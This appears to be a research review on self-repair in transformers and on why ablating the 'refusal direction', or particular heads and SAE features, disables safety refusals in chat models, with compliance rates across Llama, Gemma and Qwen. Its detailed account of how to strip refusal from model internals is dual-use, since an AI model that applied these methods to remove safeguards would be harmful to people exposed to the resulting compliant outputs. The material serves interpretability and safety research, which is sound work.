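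Rushing and Nanda found such neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On most of the tokens they examined, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had a negative effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. The effects of many other neurons shifted slightly, some up and some down, and these shifts largely cancelled out.

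Copy suppression is a form of erasure by attention heads, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described in 2023. In the sentence about Mary and John, it works in three steps:

1. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary".
2. A later head responds to the fact that "Mary" is now the leading prediction, attends to that name in the sentence and writes against it.
3. If the name movers are missing, "Mary" leads by less, so the later head writes against it less.

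Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) note in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* that the negative name movers are heads of this type. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads work against the model's own correct answers because hedging protects it from heavy penalties when it is confidently wrong. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on this task, where the negative name movers only hurt performance, and the logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. The negative name movers still grew stronger. One of the backup heads also became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

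Normalisation, erasure and copy suppression all explain why the loss from removing a component is smaller than expected. They don't obviously explain why the attention part of layer 20 in Chinchilla increased its own contribution. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation for such takeovers. Under this hypothesis, many heads can do the same job. The earliest head to detect that the job is needed does it, then writes a signal to the residual stream that it is done. If that head is missing, the residual stream still indicates that the job is needed, and a later head does it.

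Some evidence supports this hypothesis. The backup heads start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contribute less when researchers feed the heads' own output back into their input, so their contribution may depend on whether the work has already been done. By contrast, heads that do basic work, such as copying information from the previous token, don't seem to be replaceable. Rushing and Nanda call the evidence about these basic heads anecdotal and regard the hypothesis as speculative.

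### Repair as released opposition

In both erasure and copy suppression, later units already counteract a signal before anything is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. In their account, later units always counteract certain signals, and when an ablation removes such a signal, they counteract it less, which looks like repair.

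Deleting a component compares only two states, so it may not distinguish a unit that switches on when the component fails from one that always responds in proportion to it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured as the logit difference between words for "true" and words for "false".

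They then set the core's activation to chosen values, expressed as doses. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value for the statement. A dose of −1 is its value on the partner statement, which pushes the model toward the wrong verdict. A dose of 0 is halfway between the two and pushes it toward neither verdict.

On this scale, an ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, applies a dose whose size the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes towards "false" harder than a false statement would. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. These uneven doses could account for some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found. They also illustrate the false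 information that Li and Janson call spoofing.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict. They swapped the unit's activation for the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. A positive contribution E supports the correct verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Within the range from −1 to +1, they found that

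E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ (gamma) is the strength and direction of the unit's response to the core's signal. A unit with positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay, while one with negative γ is called a counterweight.

For example, one neuron in Gemma's layer 38 contributed −1.07 at a dose of +1 and +0.54 at −1, averaged over true and false statements. A line through these two points has a slope, γ, of −0.81 and an own value of −0.26, which is its value at a dose of 0, where the core carries no signal. Removing the signal therefore eliminates about three quarters of the neuron's opposition. Because the neuron opposes the core, it supports the correct verdict only after the core has begun to push for the wrong one.

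Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream units, which they call directions because each writes along a fixed direction. The slope of contribution against dose was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A unit that switched on at a threshold would have shown a flat stretch followed by a rise. The test favours a gradual response, though another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

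Two further results suggest that the coupling exists before the ablation. The size of γ correlates with how well the unit's input weights line up with what the core writes, which researchers can compute without running the model. The base models, before chat training, have the same counterweights. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

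The phrase "standing opposition" fits some of these units better than others. In Llama, 8 of the 14 units that came to support the verdict under intervention had almost no effect in the intact model. The law can describe such units because a positive own value and a negative γ cancel at a dose of +1. But someone who looked only at the intact model would call them dormant, and might have the same difficulty with dormant features that contribute to refusal.

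### Comparing the two accounts

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, while Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found one. The two groups also seem to disagree about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues checked three of their models and found that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in the units' contributions, compared with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%.

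These percentages can both be right, because they have different denominators and come from different kinds of ablation. Rushing and Nanda's is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the response of particular downstream units. Rushing and Nanda replaced everything a head writes with its output on unrelated text. This tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, especially on tokens where the head's output aligns strongly with that of other components, and those are the tokens they selected. Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two neurons, to values from a nearly identical statement. At a dose of −1, this changed the final scaling by at most 8%, and usually by less than 3%.

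The smaller figure does rule out rescaling as an explanation of the counterweights. The contributions of many units went from negative to positive, and multiplying a contribution by a positive number can't change its sign.

It is less clear that counterweights explain most self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues report how much of the verdict the counterweights restored, as a share of what the intervention had destroyed, in three of the four families:

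| Family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral | 24–25% | 8–11% |

These shares are well below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla's middle layers. They counted the response of every later layer, while Ahmad and colleagues followed only units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth. Other units may do the rest of the repair, and they may not follow the same law. The choice of units also affects the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays, so that ratio may not be typical of a whole model.

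McGrath and colleagues had already noticed that the compensation in Chinchilla was roughly proportional to what the ablation removed. This fits a mechanism that is always active better than one that switches on only after damage. But they found the pattern by comparing different prompts rather than by removing different amounts on the same prompt. The direct evidence for the law comes mainly from one true/false task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other tasks, particularly those where a model writes a longer answer, as it does when it refuses.

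### Correction between neighbouring layers

Layers can oppose each other even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what different layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions. The average cosine between them was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

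This opposition develops during training. In checkpoints of OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether the second layer was responding to the first. They scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input from zero to double its normal size, and the correction grew almost linearly with that contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer in some pairs began to write in the same direction as the missing output. This resembles the Hydra effect, although the researchers caution that it may come from a separate mechanism.

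A layer corrects the previous layer's output selectively, cancelling some of its strongest parts almost completely and reinforcing others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in the number 1,808,202, a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

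Correction of this kind would produce self-repair as a side effect, since removing a layer's output also removes the next layer's subtraction from it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two families without it are Phi and GPT-2, and Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small. None of these responses would necessarily restore refusal after directional ablation, which also erases whatever later components write along the chosen direction.

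## Why the removal covers every layer

If the refusal direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can write along it again, whether to compensate for the loss or because they would have done so anyway. Removing it at every layer erases whatever a component writes along it before another component can read it.

Arditi and colleagues apply the removal twice per layer, once after the attention part and once after the MLP. Suppose the stream x already contains nothing along the direction r, and a component then adds w. Removing r from the sum gives

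(x + w) − r(r·(x + w)) = x + (w − r(r·w))

because r·x is zero. The right-hand side is the stream that would result if the component had left out the part of w along r. Removing the direction after every write therefore has the same effect as preventing every component from writing along it. The equation holds whatever caused the component to write w. If a backup head doubles its output along r after a removal, the extra output disappears together with the usual output.

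The removal covers every token position for a similar reason. Otherwise, an attention head could copy the signal from a token where it was intact to one where the researchers had erased it. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt normally attend to the request.

### A model with three layers

A toy model with invented numbers shows the difference between the two kinds of removal. Its three layers write 2, 3 and 4 units along the refusal direction in response to a harmful request, and the model refuses if the final total is above 4. The third layer normally reads 5 units, and it compensates for each missing unit by writing an extra half unit.

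| Removal | Amount after layer 1 | Amount after layer 2 | Layer 3 writes | Final total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Refuses |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 + 1 | 8 | Refuses |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 2.5 | 6.5 | Refuses |
| After every layer | 0 | 0 | 4 + 2.5 | 0 | Complies |

Removing the direction only after layer 1 takes out 2 units. Layer 3 makes up for one of them, which leaves 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 units. Removing the direction after every layer makes layer 3 compensate more strongly and write 6.5 units, but the last removal erases them all.

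After the removal at layer 1, 8 units remain, and compensation supplies only one of them. Without compensation the total would be 7, and the model would still refuse. Removal at one layer can therefore fail even in a model with no self-repair, because later layers still make their usual contributions.

The outcome of a one-layer removal also depends on how layer 3 responds to what it reads. In the terms that Ahmad and colleagues use, layer 3 in the example above is a counterweight, since it adds more along the direction when it reads less. Suppose instead that it is a relay and writes 0.8 units for every unit it reads. In the intact model it still reads 5 and writes 4. After a removal at layer 2, it reads and writes nothing, and the model complies. After a removal at layer 1, it reads 3 and writes 2.4, and the total of 5.4 is still enough for a refusal. One well-placed removal can therefore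 disable refusal if the later layers are relays. Removal at every layer leaves 0 in either case, so a researcher who uses it doesn't need to know how the later layers respond.

Ahmad and colleagues measured counterweights for verdicts about true and false statements, at a single token, so the claim that refusal has them too is an inference. Researchers could test it by repeating the dose experiment with the amount along the refusal direction as the dose.

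In the toy model, only the final total matters, so removing the direction once, after the last layer, would work as well as removing it at every layer. But in a real model, earlier layers also read the direction, and it affects what they compute.

### Rebuilding after a removal at one layer

Experiments on other kinds of information confirm that later layers can rebuild what a removal takes out. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied passages that a model has memorised, such as the opening of a common software licence. They trained linear probes to distinguish these passages from close paraphrases and tested them on unseen passages. As a baseline, they measured how well a probe could distinguish two unmemorised paraphrases. In Pythia-70M, after the fourth of six layers, the probe for memorised text beat this baseline by 64 percentage points. Removing the probe's direction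 there cut the lead to 16 points, but the lead had partly recovered by the last layer. Rupa and Andy conclude that removing the direction at a single layer doesn't hold because later layers derive the signal again.

The parallel with refusal is incomplete because the refusal direction affects behaviour, whereas Pythia-70M reproduced the memorised text almost as well after the direction was removed as before. The protocol also fits a separate probe at each depth, so the recovered signal may lie along a different direction from the one removed.

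*Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports a similar recovery in BERT, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. The researchers removed information about parts of speech (no, verb and so on) from one layer, deleting many directions if necessary, and trained new classifiers to detect it in later layers. When BERT could see the word, removing the information from any of the first seven layers lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while removing it from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden and BERT had only the context, earlier removals did more damage than later ones. After a removal at the second layer, accuracy in the later layers never exceeded 42%.

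A likely explanation is that the model can work out the part of speech again from the word if enough layers remain. A chat model likewise still has access to a harmful request while processing it, so later layers can probably recognise the harm again after an early removal. They may or may not then write it along the same direction.

*LEACE* (2023) presents a method for erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can find it. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so erasers fitted to the intact model may miss some of the concept when researchers apply them all at once. The paper therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, passes the cleaned activations to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues this way through the model.

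The refusal experiment is crude by this standard, because Arditi and colleagues estimate one direction from the intact model and remove that same direction at every layer. This guarantees that the residual stream contains nothing along that direction, but harmful and harmless requests may still differ along others.

### What the argument leaves open

The model might restore refusal along another direction. Suppose layer 3 of the toy model compensates by writing 5 units along a direction s, perpendicular to r, and either direction can make the model refuse. Removing r leaves those 5 units unchanged, so the model still refuses.

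*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to cause something like this deliberately, to make refusal harder to disable. Its training procedure removes all the refusal directions found so far, at every layer and token position, while the model processes harmful prompts, with the aim of making the model develop a new, independent direction. This changes the weights over many training steps, whereas a repair occurs within a single answer, but the method depends on the same gap in the argument. In a more immediate example, Llama-2 70B with its default system prompt still refused nearly all harmful requests when it could write nothing along the refusal direction. We can't tell from the experiments whether this other route was active all along or only took over after the removal.

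The information may also change form before the removal reaches it. An MLP could detect a harmful request from other features in the stream and write along both r and a second direction in the same step. The removal comes after this write and erases only the part along r. Removing r at a single layer can leave even more of the information in place, because earlier layers may already have read r and converted it into something else, such as a tendency to begin with "I cannot". When the removal covers every layer, no component reads r.

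Some information may not lie along any direction. Suppose two entries of the stream have the same sign for harmful requests, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs for harmless ones, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each group averages (0, 0), so difference-in-means finds no direction to remove, but an MLP could easily separate the groups. *Amnesic Probing* warns that its method removes only information that a linear classifier can read.

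*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) suggests that such remnants may matter little in practice. The researchers used concept scrubbing to erase syntax from models trained to translate or to parse sentences. They judge from the models' performance afterwards that most of the syntax the models relied on was linear, and that anything non-linear should have a negligible effect. Translating single words, which requires no syntax, became only slightly less accurate. Syntax in a translation model may be stored differently from harm in a chat model. For refusal, the best evidence that the other routes are weak is still that most of the altered models comply.

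### Skipping a layer in Llama-3.1-8B

A 2026 replication, published as a forum post, varied the direction removed at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The author first tried single-layer removals and found that layer 12 had the greatest effect on refusal, then compared three broader removals on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

| Direction removed | Where | Compliance rate | Refusal score |
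|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction | Every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | Every layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction | Every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Compliance was just as high when the direction was removed at every layer except layer 12, so removal at layer 12 is not necessary. If refusal depended on a signal that the model can use only at that layer, leaving the layer alone should have preserved refusal. The author didn't repeat the test for each of the other 31 layers, but layer 12 had seemed the most important, so it would be surprising if removal at one of the others were indispensable.

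The author takes this as evidence that refusal is spread redundantly across the layers. That may be true, but the rewriting argument predicts the same result without redundancy. In the toy model, skipping only the removal after layer 2 leaves that layer's 3 units in place, layer 3 adds 5, and the last removal erases all 8. In Llama, neighbouring layers probably have similar directions, because each layer only adds to the stream from the previous one. The removals just before and after layer 12 would then erase much of what the removal at layer 12 would have.

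When each layer's own direction was removed instead, 97 of the 100 requests succeeded, which is harder to explain. If the direction changes from layer to layer, no single direction is removed throughout the model, and part of what one layer writes along another layer's direction can survive. The guarantee from the equation therefore no longer applies.

The refusal scores suggest that this version is weaker. If they are the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues use, a score of −3.67 means that the answer has roughly a 2.5% chance of starting with a refusal token, while −0.98 means about 27%. The compliance rate doesn't show this difference because the model always chose the most likely token. If it had chosen with some randomness, as in ordinary use, the second and third versions might have produced noticeably more refusals.

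The evidence comes from one model and has not been peer-reviewed. The difference between 97% and 98% is a single answer. The keyword search used to count refusals can also err in both directions. The few answers it counted as refusals after the removal turned out to be compliant. One contained "cannot" only because it said that the importance of something "cannot be overstated". But an answer without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful, as the original experiment on Llama-3 8B showed.

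### One layer compared with all of them

A direct test of the argument would compare a model's compliance rates on the same requests after removing the same direction at one layer and at every layer. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. The closest one, from Arditi and colleagues, doesn't support the view that the removal has to cover every layer.

Across the 13 models, subtracting the whole difference-in-means vector at all token positions, but only at the layer where it was estimated, disabled refusal about as well as removing the direction at every layer. In Llama-3 8B, both interventions left refusal phrases in 1% of the answers, and Llama Guard 2 classified 16% of the answers as safe after the subtraction and 15% after the removal.

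However, the subtraction differs slightly from a one-layer removal because it takes the same amount from every token, regardless of how much is present. Suppose that amount is 5 units. A token with 5 units along the direction ends at 0 under either method, but a token with only 1 unit ends at −4 after the subtraction instead of 0. Later layers would then have to add more than 8 units to bring that token above the toy model's threshold of 4. The subtraction may succeed because of this deficit, in which case a removal at the same layer could still fail.

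Subtracting the direction at one layer also damages the model's performance on harmless requests more than removing it at every layer does. Arditi and colleagues measured how well each altered model predicted the original model's answers to harmless requests, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. In Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with removal at every layer and to 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction did more damage on this measure in all 13 models. The model's activations on harmless requests have only a small component along the direction, so removing it barely changes them, but subtraction pushes them well outside their usual range. This is a good reason to prefer removal at every layer even if changing one layer would be enough to stop refusal.

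Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, also changed only one layer, near the middle of the model. They replaced the stream's amount along the refusal direction with a chosen value at every token position. In Llama 3 8B, setting the amount to its average on harmless requests led the model to comply with a harmful request, and setting it to its average on harmful ones led the model to refuse a harmless request. Values slightly beyond the two averages worked best, but in some of the ten models no method fully controlled refusal. A poor choice of layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

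Other one-layer experiments were less successful. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes removing directions linked to Qwen3-8B's refusals on topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The experiment covered 180 combinations of twelve layers, three types of direction and five strengths. Most refusals persisted at the lowest strength and disappeared at a higher one, but the text began to lose coherence at the highest. On the usual definition of strength, even the lowest setting subtracts twice the component along the direction, which reverses its sign. Removing exactly the component present would be a weaker intervention, which suggests that one layer is not enough for this kind of refusal.

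*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports removing 250 SAE features associated with harmful requests from Gemma-2-9B, one layer at a time. At layer 20, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 55%, while removing random features made no difference. The average score on a compliance scale from 0 to 5 rose by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31, but by only 0.05 at layer 9. The rewriting argument would explain the small effect at layer 9, since many later layers could restore the signal, but the signal may not have formed by then, leaving nothing to remove. The comparison with Arditi and colleagues is loose because these tests removed features rather than a single direction and used no more than 20 prompts per category.

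Removing the direction at every layer is more reliable, but it does not seem to be necessary in most of the models tested, which weakens layer coverage as an explanation of why the removal disables refusal. If later layers always restored the refusal signal at full strength, intervening at one middle layer would rarely work. It works in many models, which suggests that later layers write along the direction largely because it is already present in their input. It also helps that even a one-layer edit acts on the sum of what all the earlier components have written, whereas ablating a head removes only that head's output.

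### Why zero may not be neutral

Directional ablation sets the amount along the refusal direction to zero, assuming that zero means "no refusal". Marshall and colleagues argue that nothing justifies this assumption. Activations often lie far from zero, and a model usually has some level of a behaviour by default. They propose that refusal is an affine function of the stream, which is a linear function plus a constant that determines which amount along the direction is neutral.

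Their method therefore removes the direction and then puts back the harmless average. With m for the average activation on harmless prompts,

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, plain removal moved both the harmful average (7 units along r) and the harmless average (2 units) to 0. The affine version moves the harmful average to 2 units and leaves the harmless average unchanged. The two averages are then the same, because they differed only along r.

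The correction matters most when both averages are far from zero. If harmful requests averaged 45 units and harmless ones 40, the difference that carries the information would be 5 units, but plain removal would shift every activation by 40 or more. Something like this seems to happen in an RWKV model, a recurrent network that processes text differently from a transformer. When Marshall and colleagues applied directional ablation to it, the model produced strings of digits and fragments of words. When they added the harmless average back, it wrote coherent text and complied. They inspected the activations and found that plain removal was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

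Li and Janson call this problem spoofing. It appears to be small in the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, partly because their selection rules favour directions along which zero is already close to the harmless average. They do so because removing other directions would tend to change the answers to harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, removing a favoured direction then has nearly the same effect as the affine version. Zero is also more convenient when the removal covers every layer, because the harmless average can differ between layers and the affine version would need a separate constant for each.

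## Removing refusal's heads or features instead of its direction

Layer coverage can't fully explain why removing the direction works, so a direction may also be a better target than a component. The fairest test is to remove the refusal direction in one run and the heads, neurons or SAE features behind refusal in another, with everything else the same.

### Which heads write the direction

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its amount along the refusal direction r is also a sum, with one term for the original token vector x₀ and one for each component's write w:

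r·x = r·x₀ + r·w₁ + r·w₂ + …

Direct feature attribution computes these terms one by one. Arditi and colleagues used it to find the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contribute most to the refusal direction. They chose the number eight, so other heads may also write along it. If a head detects harm and a later MLP uses that signal to write along r, the method attributes the whole contribution to the MLP.

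Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight heads each write 1 unit along r, the MLPs together write 2, and the model refuses if the total is above 4. Removing one head leaves 9 units, so the model still refuses. Removing all eight leaves 2, which stops the refusal. But if the MLPs compensate by adding half a unit for each unit removed, the total is 2 + 4 = 6 and the model still refuses. Removing the direction leaves 0, regardless of how many components write along it.

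### Six heads in Llama-2 7B

Before the study of 13 models, Arditi and others looked for the heads responsible for refusal in Llama-2 7B and described the results in a forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*. They used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. When they copied the outputs of six heads at a single token position from a harmful prompt into a harmless one, the model began to refuse. Doubling the copied outputs made the refusals more explicit.

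The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector from each head's output and, because the six vectors pointed in similar directions, averaged them into one refusal direction. Subtracting this direction from the stream at the same token position and over the same few layers could stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

Arditi told a reader of the post that the model still strongly refused a harmful prompt when his team ablated all six heads, and also when they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt. He concluded that the heads are sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, which is the "or" pattern that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

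The comparison is well matched in some ways, since it uses one model, similar prompts and a direction taken from the heads themselves. It favours subtracting the direction over ablating the six heads, probably because other components also write along that direction and the subtraction offsets their contributions too. But subtraction can remove more than the six heads added, whereas ablating them can't. The evidence is also sample answers rather than compliance rates.

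### Features that stay silent until others are gone

SAE features are harder to classify than heads. Removing a feature subtracts only the amount the SAE attributes to it and leaves anything else along the same direction.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B need in order to refuse. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction at many layers. They then discarded those whose removal barely changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as refusals usually do. Many of the remaining features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

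When the researchers removed only the active features and kept the silent ones, far fewer prompts led to compliance than when they removed both. This is surprising because removing a silent feature subtracts nothing, so it should have no effect. The last column of the table gives their counts as shares of the 861 prompts.

| Model | Features found | Silent among them | Compliance, all removed | Compliance, only active ones removed |
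|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,538 | 1,656 | 33% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | 77 | 70% | 43% |

Prakash and colleagues infer that removing the active features lets the inactive ones switch on and sustain the refusal. They call these inactive features hydra features, after the Hydra effect. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This produced no compliance in Llama and five cases in Gemma, so the choice of features matters.

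The case is weaker in Llama than in Gemma. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active after the removal, but about 97% of those fired on the marker that opens the text. A chat model reads from left to right, so its state at this marker doesn't depend on the user's request, and a feature that switches on there must be responding to the removal itself. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a related study by several of the same researchers, excludes the marker because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

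In Gemma, the features were active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity at the opening marker. When the researchers activated them during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice" at a low setting, and called it illegal and declined to answer at a higher one. Llama never refused in this test, but it repeated "no" in some answers as its text broke down.

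Hydra features fit the earlier definition of self-repair, since later units compensate for what researchers removed. But Prakash and colleagues counted how many prompts changed from refusal to compliance, which doesn't measure how much of the lost signal the features restored. Their results also don't show that the features are really dormant. An SAE outputs zero for a feature until its input passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the stream can make the feature seem to turn on suddenly. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured could produce the same appearance.

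One result from Llama also fits poorly with the idea of backups. The researchers used a statistical model of how features interact to find a second group related to the first. Removing the second group alone led to compliance in 330 of 372 cases. It switched off 12% of the active features in the first group, on average, and cut the activity of the rest by 81%. If the two groups were backups for each other, removing one would have left refusal intact, so they look more like successive steps in one process. In Gemma, removing the second group alone led to compliance in only eight cases.

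If hydra features do sustain refusal, they help explain why a direction is easier to remove than a list of features. Someone who removes features has to identify the silent ones in advance. Removing the direction at every layer erases whatever a newly active feature contributes along it, even if nobody knew the feature existed, but leaves the feature's contributions in other directions.

### Harm features and refusal features

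Yeo and colleagues used the same two models to ask whether recognising harm and deciding to refuse involve different features. For each of seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refuse, they found the 20 most influential features. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven lists. The researchers call these refusal features and the others harm features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also separates features that several kinds of refusal share from those specific to one.

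Reversing the sign of the refusal features made the models comply much more often than reversing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. In Llama, reversing the harm features alone was largely ineffective.

But the harm features do influence the refusal features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a set of random features 100 times larger. It also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. The random features lowered it by at most 0.06.

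These results suggest that harm features activate refusal features, which then produce the refusal. The refusal features behave like what Ahmad and colleagues call relays, since they weaken when their input does. But Llama kept refusing after its refusal features had lost half their activity, so either the remaining half was enough or something else sustained the refusal.

The evidence for the two groups' names is weaker than the evidence for the chain. Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how many categories they appeared in, and a general feature for danger would appear in all seven even if it didn't represent a decision to refuse. Some features they count as harm features, including ones for violence and legal terms, also appear in several categories.

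Refusal features and harm features have similar average cosines with the refusal direction, 0.23 and 0.19. A cosine of 0.2 means that only 4% of a feature's squared length lies along that direction. Removing the direction therefore leaves most of such a feature intact, and removing the feature takes out much besides refusal.

### When altering a few heads is enough

Other experiments on Llama-2 7B found that removing components can disable refusal, although the six heads might suggest otherwise. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered the model's 1,024 heads one at a time. Altering most of them made almost no difference, but altering the most influential head for each request raised compliance from 4% to 64% on average across three sets of harmful requests. In Vicuna 7B, which has the same base model, compliance rose from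 27% to 55%.

They altered the heads in two ways. One forces a head to attend equally to every visible token, so its output is an average over the text. The other leaves the head's attention unchanged but shrinks its output almost to zero, which is much closer to ordinary ablation. The next table gives the change in compliance for Llama-2 7B, in percentage points. Each cell shows two averages over groups of one to five heads, the first for Malicious Instruct requests and the second for JailbreakBench.

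| How the researchers chose the heads | Equal attention | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole set of requests | +68 / +63 | +2 / 0 |
| Separately for each request | +46 / +50 | +22 / +30 |

When Zhou and colleagues chose heads for a whole set of requests, silencing them had almost no effect, but making them attend equally to all tokens disabled most refusals. Doing this to a single head was enough, with gains of 63 and 58 points. They conclude that such heads extract the information that identifies a request as harmful, and that equal attention prevents this.

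Loss of information may not be the whole reason, because a silenced head provides no information about harm either. A head that attends equally still produces output, and later layers may treat it as a sign that the request is harmless. Li and Janson would call this spoofing. We can't tell from the table, because the method selects heads separately for each kind of alteration, and the two lists of the ten most influential heads barely overlap. The head that disables refusal when it attends equally might also do so when silenced.

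This also makes the conflict with *Refusal mechanisms* less puzzling, since the heads that are sufficient for refusal need not be the ones it depends on. Arditi and his co-workers selected heads that could induce refusal on harmless prompts and then found them unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues selected heads by how much altering them changed the model's response to harmful requests.

Other studies have disabled refusal by removing more components. Zhou and colleagues list three earlier methods that altered 3% to 5% of Llama-2 7B's parameters. Compliance rates were 64% for a method that targets neurons, 58% for one that targets layers, and 73% for one that edits selected dimensions of the weight matrices. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Llama-3 began to give detailed harmful answers after the researchers ablated 50 heads.

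Qwen responded differently in that study. As more heads were ablated, it more often apologised and claimed not to understand the request. Such answers rose from none with 50 heads removed to 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A test that searches for "I'm sorry" would count them as refusals, although they may only show that the model is damaged.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and sets their contributions to zero. Removing 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Ordinary ablation can therefore strengthen refusal, and its effect evidently depends on whether the removed head promoted or suppressed refusal.

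### Whether the comparisons are matched

None of these experiments shows that a direction is always the better target. Zhou and colleagues altered three heads in Llama-2 7B and reached a compliance rate of 72%. That is between the rates Arditi and colleagues reached on the same model by removing the direction, with and without the default system prompt. The two studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods.

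Yeo and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they intervened on features and on the direction in the same models with the same requests. They treat removing the direction as the upper bound for the feature methods. They acknowledge that they removed the direction at every layer but changed features only at selected layers, which favors removing the direction. They also reversed the features' signs instead of setting them to zero, a stronger edit that favors the feature methods.

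Both SAE studies measured damage on ordinary text, using the same two models. The table shows how much each intervention raised the cross-entropy loss on Alpaca and The Pile. A negative value means the loss fell.

| Study and model | Direction removed, Alpaca / Pile | Features altered, Alpaca / Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues, Gemma | +0.05 / +0.06 | −0.05 / +0.15 |
| Prakash and colleagues, Llama | −0.01 / 0.00 | +0.38 / +0.89 |
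| Yeo and colleagues, Gemma | +0.05 / +0.09 | +0.02 / +0.04 |
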